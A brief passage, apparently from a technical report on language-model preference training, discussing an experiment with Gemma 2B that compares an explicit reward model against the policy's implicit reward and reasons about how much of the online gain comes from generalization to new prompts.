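Lin and colleagues' experiment with Gemma 2B gives the only rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from the reward model. In that small test, almost three quarters of the online gain disappeared when the policy's own implicit reward replaced the explicit reward model. The explicit model was already more accurate on familiar pairs, so the share that comes from generalizing to new prompts must be smaller.
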